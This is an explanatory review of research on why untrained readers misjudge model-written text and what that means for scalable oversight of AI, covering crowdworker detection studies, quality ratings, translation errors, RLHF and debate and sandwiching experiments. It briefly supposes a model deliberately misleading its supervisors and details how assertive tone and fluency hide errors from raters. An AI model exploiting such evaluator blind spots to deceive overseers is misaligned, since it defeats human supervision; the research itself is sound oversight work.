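# Why non-experts misjudge generated text, and what that means for overseeing AI

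## What does it mean for a person to fail at judging a text?

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Researchers usually ask people to read this text and judge its quality. Many of those readers are untrained, and studies in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have reported that they often mistake a model's writing for a person's, give weak writing high marks, or miss errors. AI safety researchers expect AI systems to do work that the people in charge cannot check, and they want ways to supervise those systems anyway. Both lines of research concern the non-expert evaluator, a person who judges a text or an answer without the knowledge, training or access to check it reliably.

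### How people rate generated text

The alternative to a human reader is a formula. The most popular ones, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. Counting takes little effort, but a summary that is correct in different words can still score badly. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, reviewed twenty years of criticism of such formulas and concluded that researchers could not do without human evaluation. They also pointed out that the formulas themselves depend on human ratings. Researchers test a formula by comparing its scores with those ratings, and they train newer formulas on them, so faulty ratings distort both the tests and the newer formulas. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, called human judgment the "gold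 standard" of the field, and a later review, *Text Generation* (2024), still ranked it as the most reliable way to assess the subtler and more subjective aspects of a text.

The judges were often crowdworkers, whom researchers or companies pay per small task through an online platform. The best known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed on 30 September 2026. At one time more than 500,000 workers had signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) by Kauffman, who did the work full-time. The tasks ranged from surveys to content moderation and AI training, and the pay was typically poor. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) puts it at a few cents a task, and cites a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of the workers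 were by then using AI to do the tasks. Some of the later "human" ratings may therefore have involved little human reading.

Natural language researchers began using the platform early. Snow and colleagues claimed in 2008 that a handful of crowdworkers could replace one expert rater. Later results were less encouraging. Gehrmann and colleagues report that in a 2010 study by Gillick and Liu, crowdworkers judged the language of machine-written summaries better than they judged the content.

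In a typical task, a worker reads a text and answers a question such as "How coherent is this?" by picking a number on a Likert scale, a row of ordered options running from worst to best. A rater who has given one text the lowest mark cannot show that the next is even worse, and *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) illustrates this problem with weather reports. Many researchers therefore ask for comparisons. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), workers on Mechanical Turk saw a question with two model-written answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. They had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit. The researchers admitted only workers in the United States who had finished more than 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%, a requirement that tested their work record but not their knowledge of the question.

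Closer reading costs far more. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a protocol for finding factual errors that took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30 for each 300-word text. Clark's team paid US$1.25 for five passages, and the task was to guess who had written each one.

### Source, quality and error

"Judge this text" can mean several jobs, and a reader may do one well and another badly. Take an invented passage about an invented bridge:

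> The Marrow Bridge opened in 1911 after four years of work. Edith Lowe, who designed it, hung the deck from rods of cast iron, since cast iron bears a pull better than steel does. The bridge closed for repairs in 1931, having carried the town's traffic for thirty years without an accident.

Suppose that a language model wrote it, and that the town archive names somebody else as the designer.

Source identification means deciding whether a person or a model wrote the text. A model wrote this passage. Quality rating means scoring the text on some property, such as fluency, for which this passage deserves a high score. Error detection means finding what is false, contradictory or unsupported. The passage has three such errors. In fact, 1911 to 1931 is twenty years, cast iron is weak under tension while steel is much stronger, and Edith Lowe did not design the bridge.

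If a model writes a passage with three errors, readers can misjudge it in different ways. One reader wrongly decides that a person wrote it, but gives it a fair fluency rating of six out of seven and catches one of the errors, a mistake in the dates. Another reader correctly answers "a model" because the prose seems too smooth, but gets everything that matters to a user of the text wrong, rating its accuracy seven out of seven and noticing none of the errors.

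Readers can judge a text's quality correctly without being able to tell who wrote it. If a model wrote local history as well as a local historian does, a perfect judge of quality would give both the same marks and could not use quality to tell them apart. When readers cannot identify the source, we cannot tell from their guesses alone whether they were careless or the text was as good as a person's in every respect they were able to examine.

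It is harder to tell when someone has failed at rating quality, because researchers often don't define what they are asking. Howcroft and colleagues (2020), whose count Gehrmann and colleagues repeat, found 204 named dimensions of quality in 165 papers and could reduce them only to 71 distinct criteria. Papers used the word "fluency" for 15 of these. More than half of the 478 rating questions they examined had no definition of the criterion. A seven for the bridge passage is fair if it rates fluency but a mistake if it rates accuracy, so a seven for "overall quality" could be either, depending on what the rater took the words to mean. Gillick and Liu's study gives some evidence of how crowdworkers interpret an undefined criterion. The crowdworkers' overall marks followed their marks for language much more closely than the experts' did.

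Errors are less open to interpretation. Researchers can test whether readers find them by asking readers to mark the faulty words, since a rating on a scale doesn't show where the errors are. *Text Generation* describes two such schemes. In Scarecrow, crowdworkers mark several types of error in human and machine text. The Multidimensional Quality Metric is a similar scheme for translation.

### Chance, agreement and confidence

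Chance accuracy is the share of right answers that guessing would produce. If half of 100 passages come from a model, a reader who flips a coin will get about 50 right, and so will one who always answers "a person". On questions with four options, guessing yields 25%. The mix of passages also matters. If 80 of the 100 are human, a reader can score 80% by always answering "a person", without reading anything. High scores from luck are also more likely in small samples. With an even split, a reader flipping a coin will get 56 or more right out of 100 about one time in seven, but 560 or more out of 1,000 only roughly once in ten thousand tries.

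Accuracy can only be measured against a known right answer. Most quality ratings don't have one, so researchers instead check whether raters agree with one another. Raw agreement overstates their consistency, because two people who both say "good" most of the time will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

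*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which Meg and Owen each sort the same ten items into 0s and 1s. They disagree on four items, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Of their twenty verdicts, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ about 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which means that their agreement on six of the ten items is barely better than chance.

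Social scientists commonly want an agreement score (alpha) of 0.8 before they rely on a set of ratings, and discard ratings that score below 0.667. A review by Amidei and colleagues of ten years of agreement figures, summarised by Gehrmann and colleagues, found that almost all text evaluation studies failed to meet such standards. Amidei's team thought that much of the variation was legitimate, since raters differ in experience and taste. A low alpha is a more serious problem when the question has a correct answer. But a high alpha doesn't prove that raters are accurate, because two readers who both believe that spelling mistakes are a sign of machine writing can agree on every passage and be wrong about most of them.

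A judge is well calibrated if the answers they give with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions, claiming 80% confidence on half of them and 60% on the rest. If they get 30 of the first 50 right, their accuracy is 60%, which is 20 points below their confidence. If they get 29 of the other 50 right, their accuracy is 58%, which is 2 points below. The average gap, 11 points, is the calibration error. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) computes it this way over five levels of confidence. Calibration is separate from skill. Somebody who guesses blindly at four-option questions and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but no use as a judge. For supervision, though, a confident mistake is worse than a hesitant one, because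 people are less likely to check it.

### From rating text to supervising AI

Human ratings also shape the models themselves through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use the choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they let the language model produce many answers and adjust it towards those that score well. In the standard version, set out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the predicted chance that a person prefers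 answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores: P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The reward model learns from what people chose, whatever their reasons were. RLHF was behind the success of ChatGPT, but Lambert describes it as now just one part of the later stages of training, alongside a newer method that rewards answers in domains where correctness can be verified.

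All of this works only to the extent that the people comparing answers can tell which is better. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably even where they know or can do more than their supervisors. The supervision may consist of labels, reward signals or critiques, and Bowman and colleagues want it to work even when a model is deliberately misleading its supervisors. Researchers can't score an experiment if nobody can check the answers, so they pick questions whose answers somebody knows and judges who cannot find those answers unaided. Sandwiching and debate experiments both use this approach. In sandwiching, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model more able than they are, while in debate, two informed parties argue for opposing answers in front of a less informed judge.

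Judges lack different things in different experiments, and the bridge passage has an error to match each case. Some judges lack knowledge. They can reread the sentence about cast iron and see nothing wrong, just as most adults cannot answer the professional exam questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test that Bowman and colleagues used. Others lack time. Anyone who can subtract will find the slip between 1911 and 1931, given a moment to look, but the same team gave its readers five minutes for questions from QuALITY, a set built on stories of about 5,000 words that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Others lack access to the source. A reader who cannot open the archive cannot discover that Edith Lowe did not design the bridge, however patient they are or however much engineering they know. Summaries can introduce errors of this sort. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example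 of a summary that turns a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor", an error that readers cannot detect without the original article.

"Non-expert" in this sense describes a person's situation on a particular task. A nurse doing crowdwork may be an expert on drug doses but a non-expert on a short story with only five minutes to judge it. Crowdworkers tend to be short of time, since those paid by the piece lose money by reading slowly, and they lack access to the source when a rating task shows a summary without its article. A crowdworker who misses an error may therefore lack knowledge, time or access, and the remedy depends on which. With ten more minutes, a reader would catch the thirty-year slip, but would catch the cast iron error only if they could also look it up.

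## Can non-experts tell model text from human text?

The best-known evidence that untrained readers misjudge generated text comes from an experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which readers judged whether a person or a model wrote a passage. Readers can do this task without looking anything up, and the researcher always knows the right answer.

### Crowdworkers and the coin flip

Clark's team tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and its much larger successor, GPT-3 (2020). For each of three genres (stories, local news and recipes), they gathered 50 human texts and 50 from each model. The human stories came from Reddit and all began "Once upon a time". To get comparable text from a model, the researchers showed it three human examples and then an opening to continue, such as a real headline and the article's first sentence, or a dish's name and ingredients. They cut off every text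 soon after its hundredth word.

The readers were 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 130 for each combination of model and type of text. Each worker read five passages, some by people and some by one model, and rated each as definitely human-written, possibly human-written, possibly machine-generated or definitely machine-generated. They also had to comment on each choice. The researchers discarded anyone who copied the passage, wrote something vague or ignored the instructions. They rejected 445 people over the whole project, nearly one in five, so workers who clicked at random probably don't explain the results on their own.

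Workers who saw GPT-2's texts correctly judged whether a person or a model had written them 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, accuracy dropped to 49.9%, no better than chance. It fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. On news, accuracy with GPT-3 was 51%, close to the 52% that Brown and colleagues reported for news articles in a different set-up when they introduced the model in 2020.

The workers barely agreed with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha for the GPT-3 passages was 0.03 on stories, 0.05 on news and 0.00 on recipes. Different workers seem to have followed different cues, but they shared a tendency to guess "human". They did so about two-thirds of the time, although people had written only half of the passages, and they correctly identified little more than a third of GPT-3's.

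About half of the workers' answers were "definitely", whichever model they were tested on. Workers who could not tell model text from human text at all were about as confident as those who sometimes could.

The researchers sorted 150 of the workers' comments on the GPT-3 task to find out what they were looking at. Reasons about form, such as spelling or tone, made up 47% of the total, and reasons about content only 25%. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 already wrote fluently, and because some workers took formality, clarity and grammatical errors as signs of a person while others took them as signs of a machine. One worker wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer". Another read GPT-3's story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and decided that a machine would not understand such a detail.

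### Three short lessons

Clark's team then tried to teach the task without making it much longer or more expensive. They recruited 1,170 new workers and gave each worker one of three lessons before showing them the same GPT-3 passages.

The first lesson was a set of written instructions that told workers to look for repetition and factual problems and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Accuracy was 52%. In the second lesson, workers practised on three passages and saw the right answer with a short explanation after each guess. Their accuracy was 55%. The third lesson paired each practice passage, human or machine, with one of the other kind and asked which the machine had written. It took the most reading, so the researchers raised the pay from US$1.25 to US$2.25, but accuracy was only 53%.

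Only the practice passages produced a statistically reliable gain overall. The gain was about nine points on stories, six on recipes and two on news, but it was not reliable for any single type of text. The researchers suspected that the passages helped with stories because they corrected the belief that machines cannot be creative.

The practice did change how people read. Half of the reasons they gave now concerned content, up from a quarter. They also became more confident, with "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to about 65%, while accuracy rose by only five points. An overseer who gave raters this practice and then trusted their confident answers more would be relying on confidence that had risen more than accuracy.

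An earlier experiment with GPT-2 suggests that more practice may work better. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, showed raters the first few words of a passage and asked them to guess whether a human or a model wrote it. They then repeatedly doubled the length and asked again, up to 192 tokens (roughly 150 words). Mechanical Turk workers scored around 50% even on the full passages. University students, who first went through ten examples as a group with the researchers, scored 71.4%, and the best of them scored 85% or more.

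The ten examples may not be the reason the students scored higher, because the researchers changed both the readers and the training. The students may have been more careful than the workers or better at English, and no untrained students took part. The weaker model can't explain the whole gap, since Clark's untrained workers scored only 57.9% on GPT-2.

Ippolito's team also found that people and software rely on different clues to identify generated text. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program that produces the text picks one. If it picks only from the 40 most likely words, it avoids the odd choices that help people recognize generated text. The students found this text the hardest to identify, with 64% accuracy, compared with 71% when the program could pick any word. A trained classifier was more accurate on the restricted text, at 88%, than on the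 unrestricted text, at 79%. Restricted text uses common words too often, a pattern that software can measure but readers don't notice. Developers who tune a model until people stop noticing anything strange may therefore leave its text just as easy for software to detect.

### Ratings of quality have the same weakness

Researchers who evaluate models more often ask raters how good a text is than who wrote it. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested this practice in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They trained a GPT-2 model further on short stories from Reddit, gave it 200 prompts that Reddit users had also answered, and asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate both sets of stories from 1 to 5. They expected the human stories to be the obvious winners because the model's stories often wandered away from the prompt.

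They asked for four ratings: grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three workers rated each story. In the first version of the task a worker saw only one kind of story, and the team ran the human stories on three different days with new workers each time. In the second version each worker rated a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt, side by side. Three English teachers also rated both sets, separately. The average scores for coherence and relevance were:

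| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

When crowdworkers saw either GPT-2's stories or human writers' stories, but not both, they gave the two similar marks. A researcher using only the third day's ratings would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did. When workers saw the two kinds of story side by side, the gap in relevance grew to almost 0.8 points, mostly because GPT-2's marks fell. So the workers could tell that a story had strayed from its prompt, but without a better story next to it they had no standard to judge it by.

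Neither the teachers nor the Mechanical Turk workers rated GPT-2's grammar below that of people, and the teachers rated it slightly higher, 4.56 to 4.50. GPT-2's faults were in the content, which a hurried reader is likely to skip, and many workers rushed. Mechanical Turk's reported times overstated how long they spent on each story, because workers accepted several tasks at once and then worked through them. Karpinska and colleagues therefore measured the time between submissions. For one worker, the platform reported an average of 360 seconds per story when the real figure was 22. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, with the share ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments. When the researchers removed these workers from one day's results, the coherence score for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' score.

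The teachers took about 70 seconds over a human story and 87 over one by GPT-2. They did not know that a machine had written the GPT-2 stories, and they spent the extra time trying to work out what the author could have meant. The crowdworkers spent less time on the GPT-2 stories, averaging 92 seconds compared with 135 for the human ones. The teachers cost little more, at US$187.50 for 200 stories compared with US$144 for the crowdworkers.

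It isn't certain that the teachers did better because they were teachers. They rated the 200 human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so they had recently read what people wrote for the same prompts. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to calibrate their ratings, but most crowdworkers rated only one or two. Three other teachers, hired on the freelance platform Upwork, also distinguished the two sets, but they worked under the same arrangement. Practice could explain some of the gap between the teachers and the crowdworkers.

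### Lay readers and newer models

People have had years to get used to generated text since GPT-2 and GPT-3, but their average accuracy has hardly changed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a 2026 study of Amazon reviews, cites accuracy of 50–52% for AI-written self-presentations, across six experiments with 4,600 participants. For poetry it cites 46.6%, and readers preferred the rhythm and beauty of the AI poems. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that readers also struggled to tell AI short stories from human ones, and often rated the AI versions higher until they learned who had written them.

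In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found 24 accuracy figures for text, only two of which were clearly above 50%. Hungarian readers identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time. In a study of 21 women who chatted with an unseen partner, those who knew it might be a chatbot guessed right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not.

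That count probably understates people's accuracy slightly, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course were 97% and 99% accurate at spotting AI-written statements, but with only two raters, no score could have counted as better than chance. Still, accuracy was near chance in most of the larger studies of text.

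News has received the most attention. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and model and human text received almost the same average scores. However, only about 2% of the fragments were human-written, and all six models were already old by 2026. In *Interrupting the Chain*, a 2026 study of disinformation, readers correctly identified the origin of AI-written news 44.6% of the time when it was true and 58.6% of the time when it was fake. Perhaps some readers who doubted a story also doubted that a person had written it. If so, part of their success on fake news came from doubting the facts rather than recognising a machine's style.

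### When the crowd uses a model too

One study in Ramos's review drew its 600 readers from Mechanical Turk, and by 2025 researchers could no longer safely assume that answers from that platform came from people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found far more use of language models there than the 2023 estimate of up to 46%. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers, and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted.

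The researchers suspected participants of using a model if they copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted to using one. By this test, 8% of the 50 people on Prolific had used a model, compared with 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small and the researchers could not confirm individual cases, but neither problem comes close to explaining the gap. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

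When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users chose a scientist or technologist, and Alan Turing was a favourite. Only one of the other participants chose someone from those fields. Xu and Malkin then blocked copying and pasting for a new group on Mechanical Turk. They could attribute model use to at least 27.5% of this group, a much lower share than before, but 29.4% of the responses were now nearly worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

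Researchers know about the problem but lack a good way to deal with it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers, most commonly to evaluate the output of models. Only 44 of the 100 had noticed answers written by a model. The most experienced noticed more than those with a year or two of practice, so others may have missed them. Of the 44, 28 treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. This sign may be unreliable, because the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model were no faster than the rest. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for the others.

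The experiments by Clark, Karpinska and Ippolito all predate ChatGPT, so their workers most likely made the mistakes themselves. Workers in newer Mechanical Turk studies may have used a model, but the evidence for this comes from open-ended questions, and nobody has shown that workers also hand over tasks in which they only tick a box. If they did, the effect on accuracy would depend on the models available that year. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed 72 models one document at a time and asked who had written it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 55% on who had written the prose, the same as Clark's workers after their most effective training. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, scored 94%. A worker who passed the question to a current model would do better than nearly every lay reader in this section.

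### The clues are there

Clark's result did not show whether readers had missed signs that a model wrote the text or whether there were no signs to find. Software has since shown that newer text does contain such signs. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the documents that a model had written in full, and mislabeled one human author's work as generated across 9,687 documents. Those documents averaged about 750 words, far more than Clark's workers saw, but detectors can also work on short passages. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the commercial detector Pangram and found error rates close to zero, which largely held up on passages of under 50 words.

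So when lay readers score 50% on such text, they are missing differences between it and human writing. These differences aren't necessarily faults. For example, in one set of news-style articles by GPT-4o, 63% included someone named Emily or Sarah.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that people can identify model text, as detection software does. They took non-fiction articles from eight American publications and had a model write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Freelancers, paid US$2 per article, then read batches of 60, half of them written by humans. For each article, they judged whether a human or a model wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, marked the phrases that influenced their decision, and explained their reasoning in a paragraph.

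Four of the freelancers either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. They correctly identified 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as model-written, barely better than guessing. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. One of the first five recruits, however, edited model-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers found four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. Together, these five identified 92.7% of the model-written articles and mislabeled only 3–4% of the human ones, without any training or feedback.

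Russell and colleagues then tested the five on text from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on paraphrased text, and on text from o1-pro, a stronger OpenAI model. Finally, they told o1-pro to avoid the clues the five had described. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong once.

Individually, the five readers were less reliable than their majority vote. One of them took slang and contractions as signs of a person, which worked until o1-pro began to use both. This reader caught 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. The other four outvoted this reader because they looked at different things, such as how natural the quotations sounded or whether the details served any purpose. Clark's workers also used varied clues, but most of those clues carried no information, so a vote would have helped little.

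### What separates the two groups?

The readers in Karpinska's study, who spent 13 seconds on each text, show that attention matters, but attention alone isn't enough. The four unsuccessful readers in Russell's study had to mark phrases and write a paragraph about every article, and they still did little better than chance.

Knowing the subject helps less than one might expect. Ramos lists a study in which 20 experienced surgeons read full manuscripts from their own field and identified the author 54% of the time. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Their expertise gave them little insight into how a model writes, but they can presumably judge the content better than a layperson, which matters more when the job is to catch errors.

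The unsuccessful readers share a mistaken picture of machine writing. In 2021, some of Clark's workers expected a machine to use bad grammar. Russell's four non-users made the same mistake with much newer models. They thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, but the human articles contained more errors. They also attributed any fancy word to AI, while the successful five knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-users attributed anything in a neutral tone to AI as well, so they mistook many journalists' articles for AI text.

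The evidence conflicts on whether using the models gives people a better picture of what generated text is like. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech readers pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. How often the readers used AI did not predict their accuracy. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, a 2025 study of detection in several languages, cites 2024 work by Chein and colleagues in which the ability to solve unfamiliar problems predicted success, but more exposure to mixed human and AI content online did not.

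These findings may be compatible with Russell's. Her five successful readers used models to write and edit, which requires close attention to the prose, while some of those who failed used models for other things. Asking a chatbot for a recipe every day may teach a person very little about its style. The Czech passages were also shorter, at about 100 words, while Russell's articles were up to 1,000. But Russell had nine readers in all, and none of these studies randomly assigned people to spend a year editing model text, so it may be that people who are good with words are more likely to take such work.

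The evidence for feedback is stronger because Milička and colleagues assigned it at random. Readers who learned after each pair whether they had been right averaged 65.1%, against 55.4% for those who learned only at the end. The feedback group improved over its 17 scored pairs and was clearly ahead in the second half. Clark's three practice passages look like too few, though the tasks in these studies differ too much to fix a number. Ippolito's students saw ten examples, Karpinska's teachers wanted 10 to 20 stories to calibrate their scores, and Loth's readers became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 fragments before fatigue set in at about 30.

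Feedback also made the readers' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without it, the Czech readers were least accurate when they were most confident, and fell below 50% at the top of the confidence scale. One reason was that they tended to assume the easier text was the human one. Their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when that was true, against about three times in the feedback group. Several readers without feedback were wrong on almost every pair, which guessing can't explain. They could evidently see a difference between the texts but had drawn the wrong conclusion about which one came from the machine.

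## Do non-experts notice errors in fluent text?

A supervisor can oversee a model without knowing whether a person or the model wrote an answer, as long as they can tell whether the answer is right. To test whether people can do this, researchers need to know where the errors are. They either ask better-informed people to find the errors or plant some themselves. The first method can leave errors uncounted, because better-informed people also miss some.

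### Crowdworkers and professional translators

A machine translation can read well and still misstate the original, but someone who knows both languages can check it. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, ranks systems by human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated news translations from its 2020 contest. Professional translators marked the errors in ten versions of the same texts for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Some versions were by human translators and the rest by machines. Under the scheme they used, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a major error, such as a wrong meaning, usually carried a penalty of five points and a minor error one point.

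A second group of professionals and a group of crowdworkers gave the same translations marks from 0 to 6. These are some of the scores for Chinese to English, with each version's rank out of ten:

| Translation | Professionals, error points (fewer is better) | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 3.43 (1st) | 4.34 (1st) | 5.09 (2nd) |
| Human B | 3.62 (2nd) | 4.29 (2nd) | 5.03 (7th) |
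| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.03 (3rd) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.04 (5th) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.34 (7th) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.11 (1st) |
| Online-B (machine) | 5.85 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 4.83 (10th) |

Both groups of professionals ranked the human translations first, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first. The professionals who used the crowdworkers' scale ranked the versions almost exactly as those who marked errors did, so the difference came mainly from the raters, not the rating method. Eight of the crowdworkers' ten average scores were within 0.12 points of each other, so part of their order may be luck. But on the same scale, the professionals rated both human translations at least a quarter of a point above every machine translation.

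The crowdworkers probably missed errors of meaning. The machine translations had about 50% more error points for accuracy than the human ones but only about 10% more for fluency, so a reader who mostly noticed how fluent the English was would have seen little difference.

WMT's own raters for this language pair did even worse, ranking Human B last of nine. They were crowdworkers who compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese original, so a correct translation could look wrong to them if it used different words. For German, linguists paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked this version above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag's team concluded that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check.

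The professionals' ratings are an imperfect standard because some were stricter than others. In Chinese-to-English translation, the strictest professional gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient 3.50. But each professional rated all ten versions of every document they received, so differences in strictness alone could not have put the human translations ahead.

Earlier research supported using crowdworkers to rate translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that this research used older systems and may not apply to better ones. A fluent mistranslation takes more skill to catch than a garbled sentence, which anyone can see is bad.

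### Does a confident tone hide errors?

Crowdworkers also misjudge text in their own language. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked native English speakers to check model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, including false statements and contradictions. A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. These scores fell most when a model had refused to answer, and much less when it had made factual errors.

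To test workers' attention, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Workers rated it below the other answer on the screen more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in the swapped-in answers, although the researchers had told them to judge truth regardless of the request. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then assumed it was also false.

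In a second experiment, Hosking and his colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write either assertively or cautiously, and a third group of readers confirmed that the tone had changed. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledged that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

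Other features of style may mislead people in the same way. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of cited sources.

In a more recent study, *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public 15 pieces of chatbot advice about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The researchers, rather than a clinician, judged five of the pieces inaccurate. Tone made little difference to whether people would follow the advice, but this was a weak test because participants thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased things, and the researchers did not vary tone independently of accuracy.

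In the same survey, between 42% and 77% of laypeople disagreed that an inaccurate medical answer was accurate, depending on the case. They did best on heartburn, and worst on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision. They also rejected some good advice, with 30% disagreeing with an accurate answer about a child's fever. People who felt confident about understanding health information did not trust the advice significantly more or less than others.

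### Tasks that suit non-experts

On some tasks, untrained people do as well as experts. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already labelled. Ten workers labelled each item, and the researchers averaged their answers or took a majority vote.

In one task, workers read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". Their combined answers matched the experts' 89.7% of the time, close to the 91% to 96% rate at which experts agree with one another. In another task, workers decided whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their vote differed from the official answer in only one of 177 passages, and a check showed that the official answer was wrong.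 When workers rated the emotions in headlines, it took four workers on average to match one expert, but even ten were not enough when the emotion was fear. All 21,690 labels cost less than US$26.

In all these tasks, everything the worker needs is on the screen, and the only knowledge required is what most adults already have. Workers choose from a few options or enter a number, so they do not have to work out what might be wrong. In the invented passage about the Marrow Bridge, the question "Is it thirty years from 1911 to 1931?" would be a task of this kind. "Is anything wrong with this passage?" is much harder, because the reader has to decide which claims to doubt.

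Taking a majority vote helps only if most people tend towards the right answer. If nine people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time. If a misleading cue cuts each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 27% of the time. A vote can therefore correct individual carelessness, but if an assertive tone fools most of the voters, the result will be worse than asking one person.

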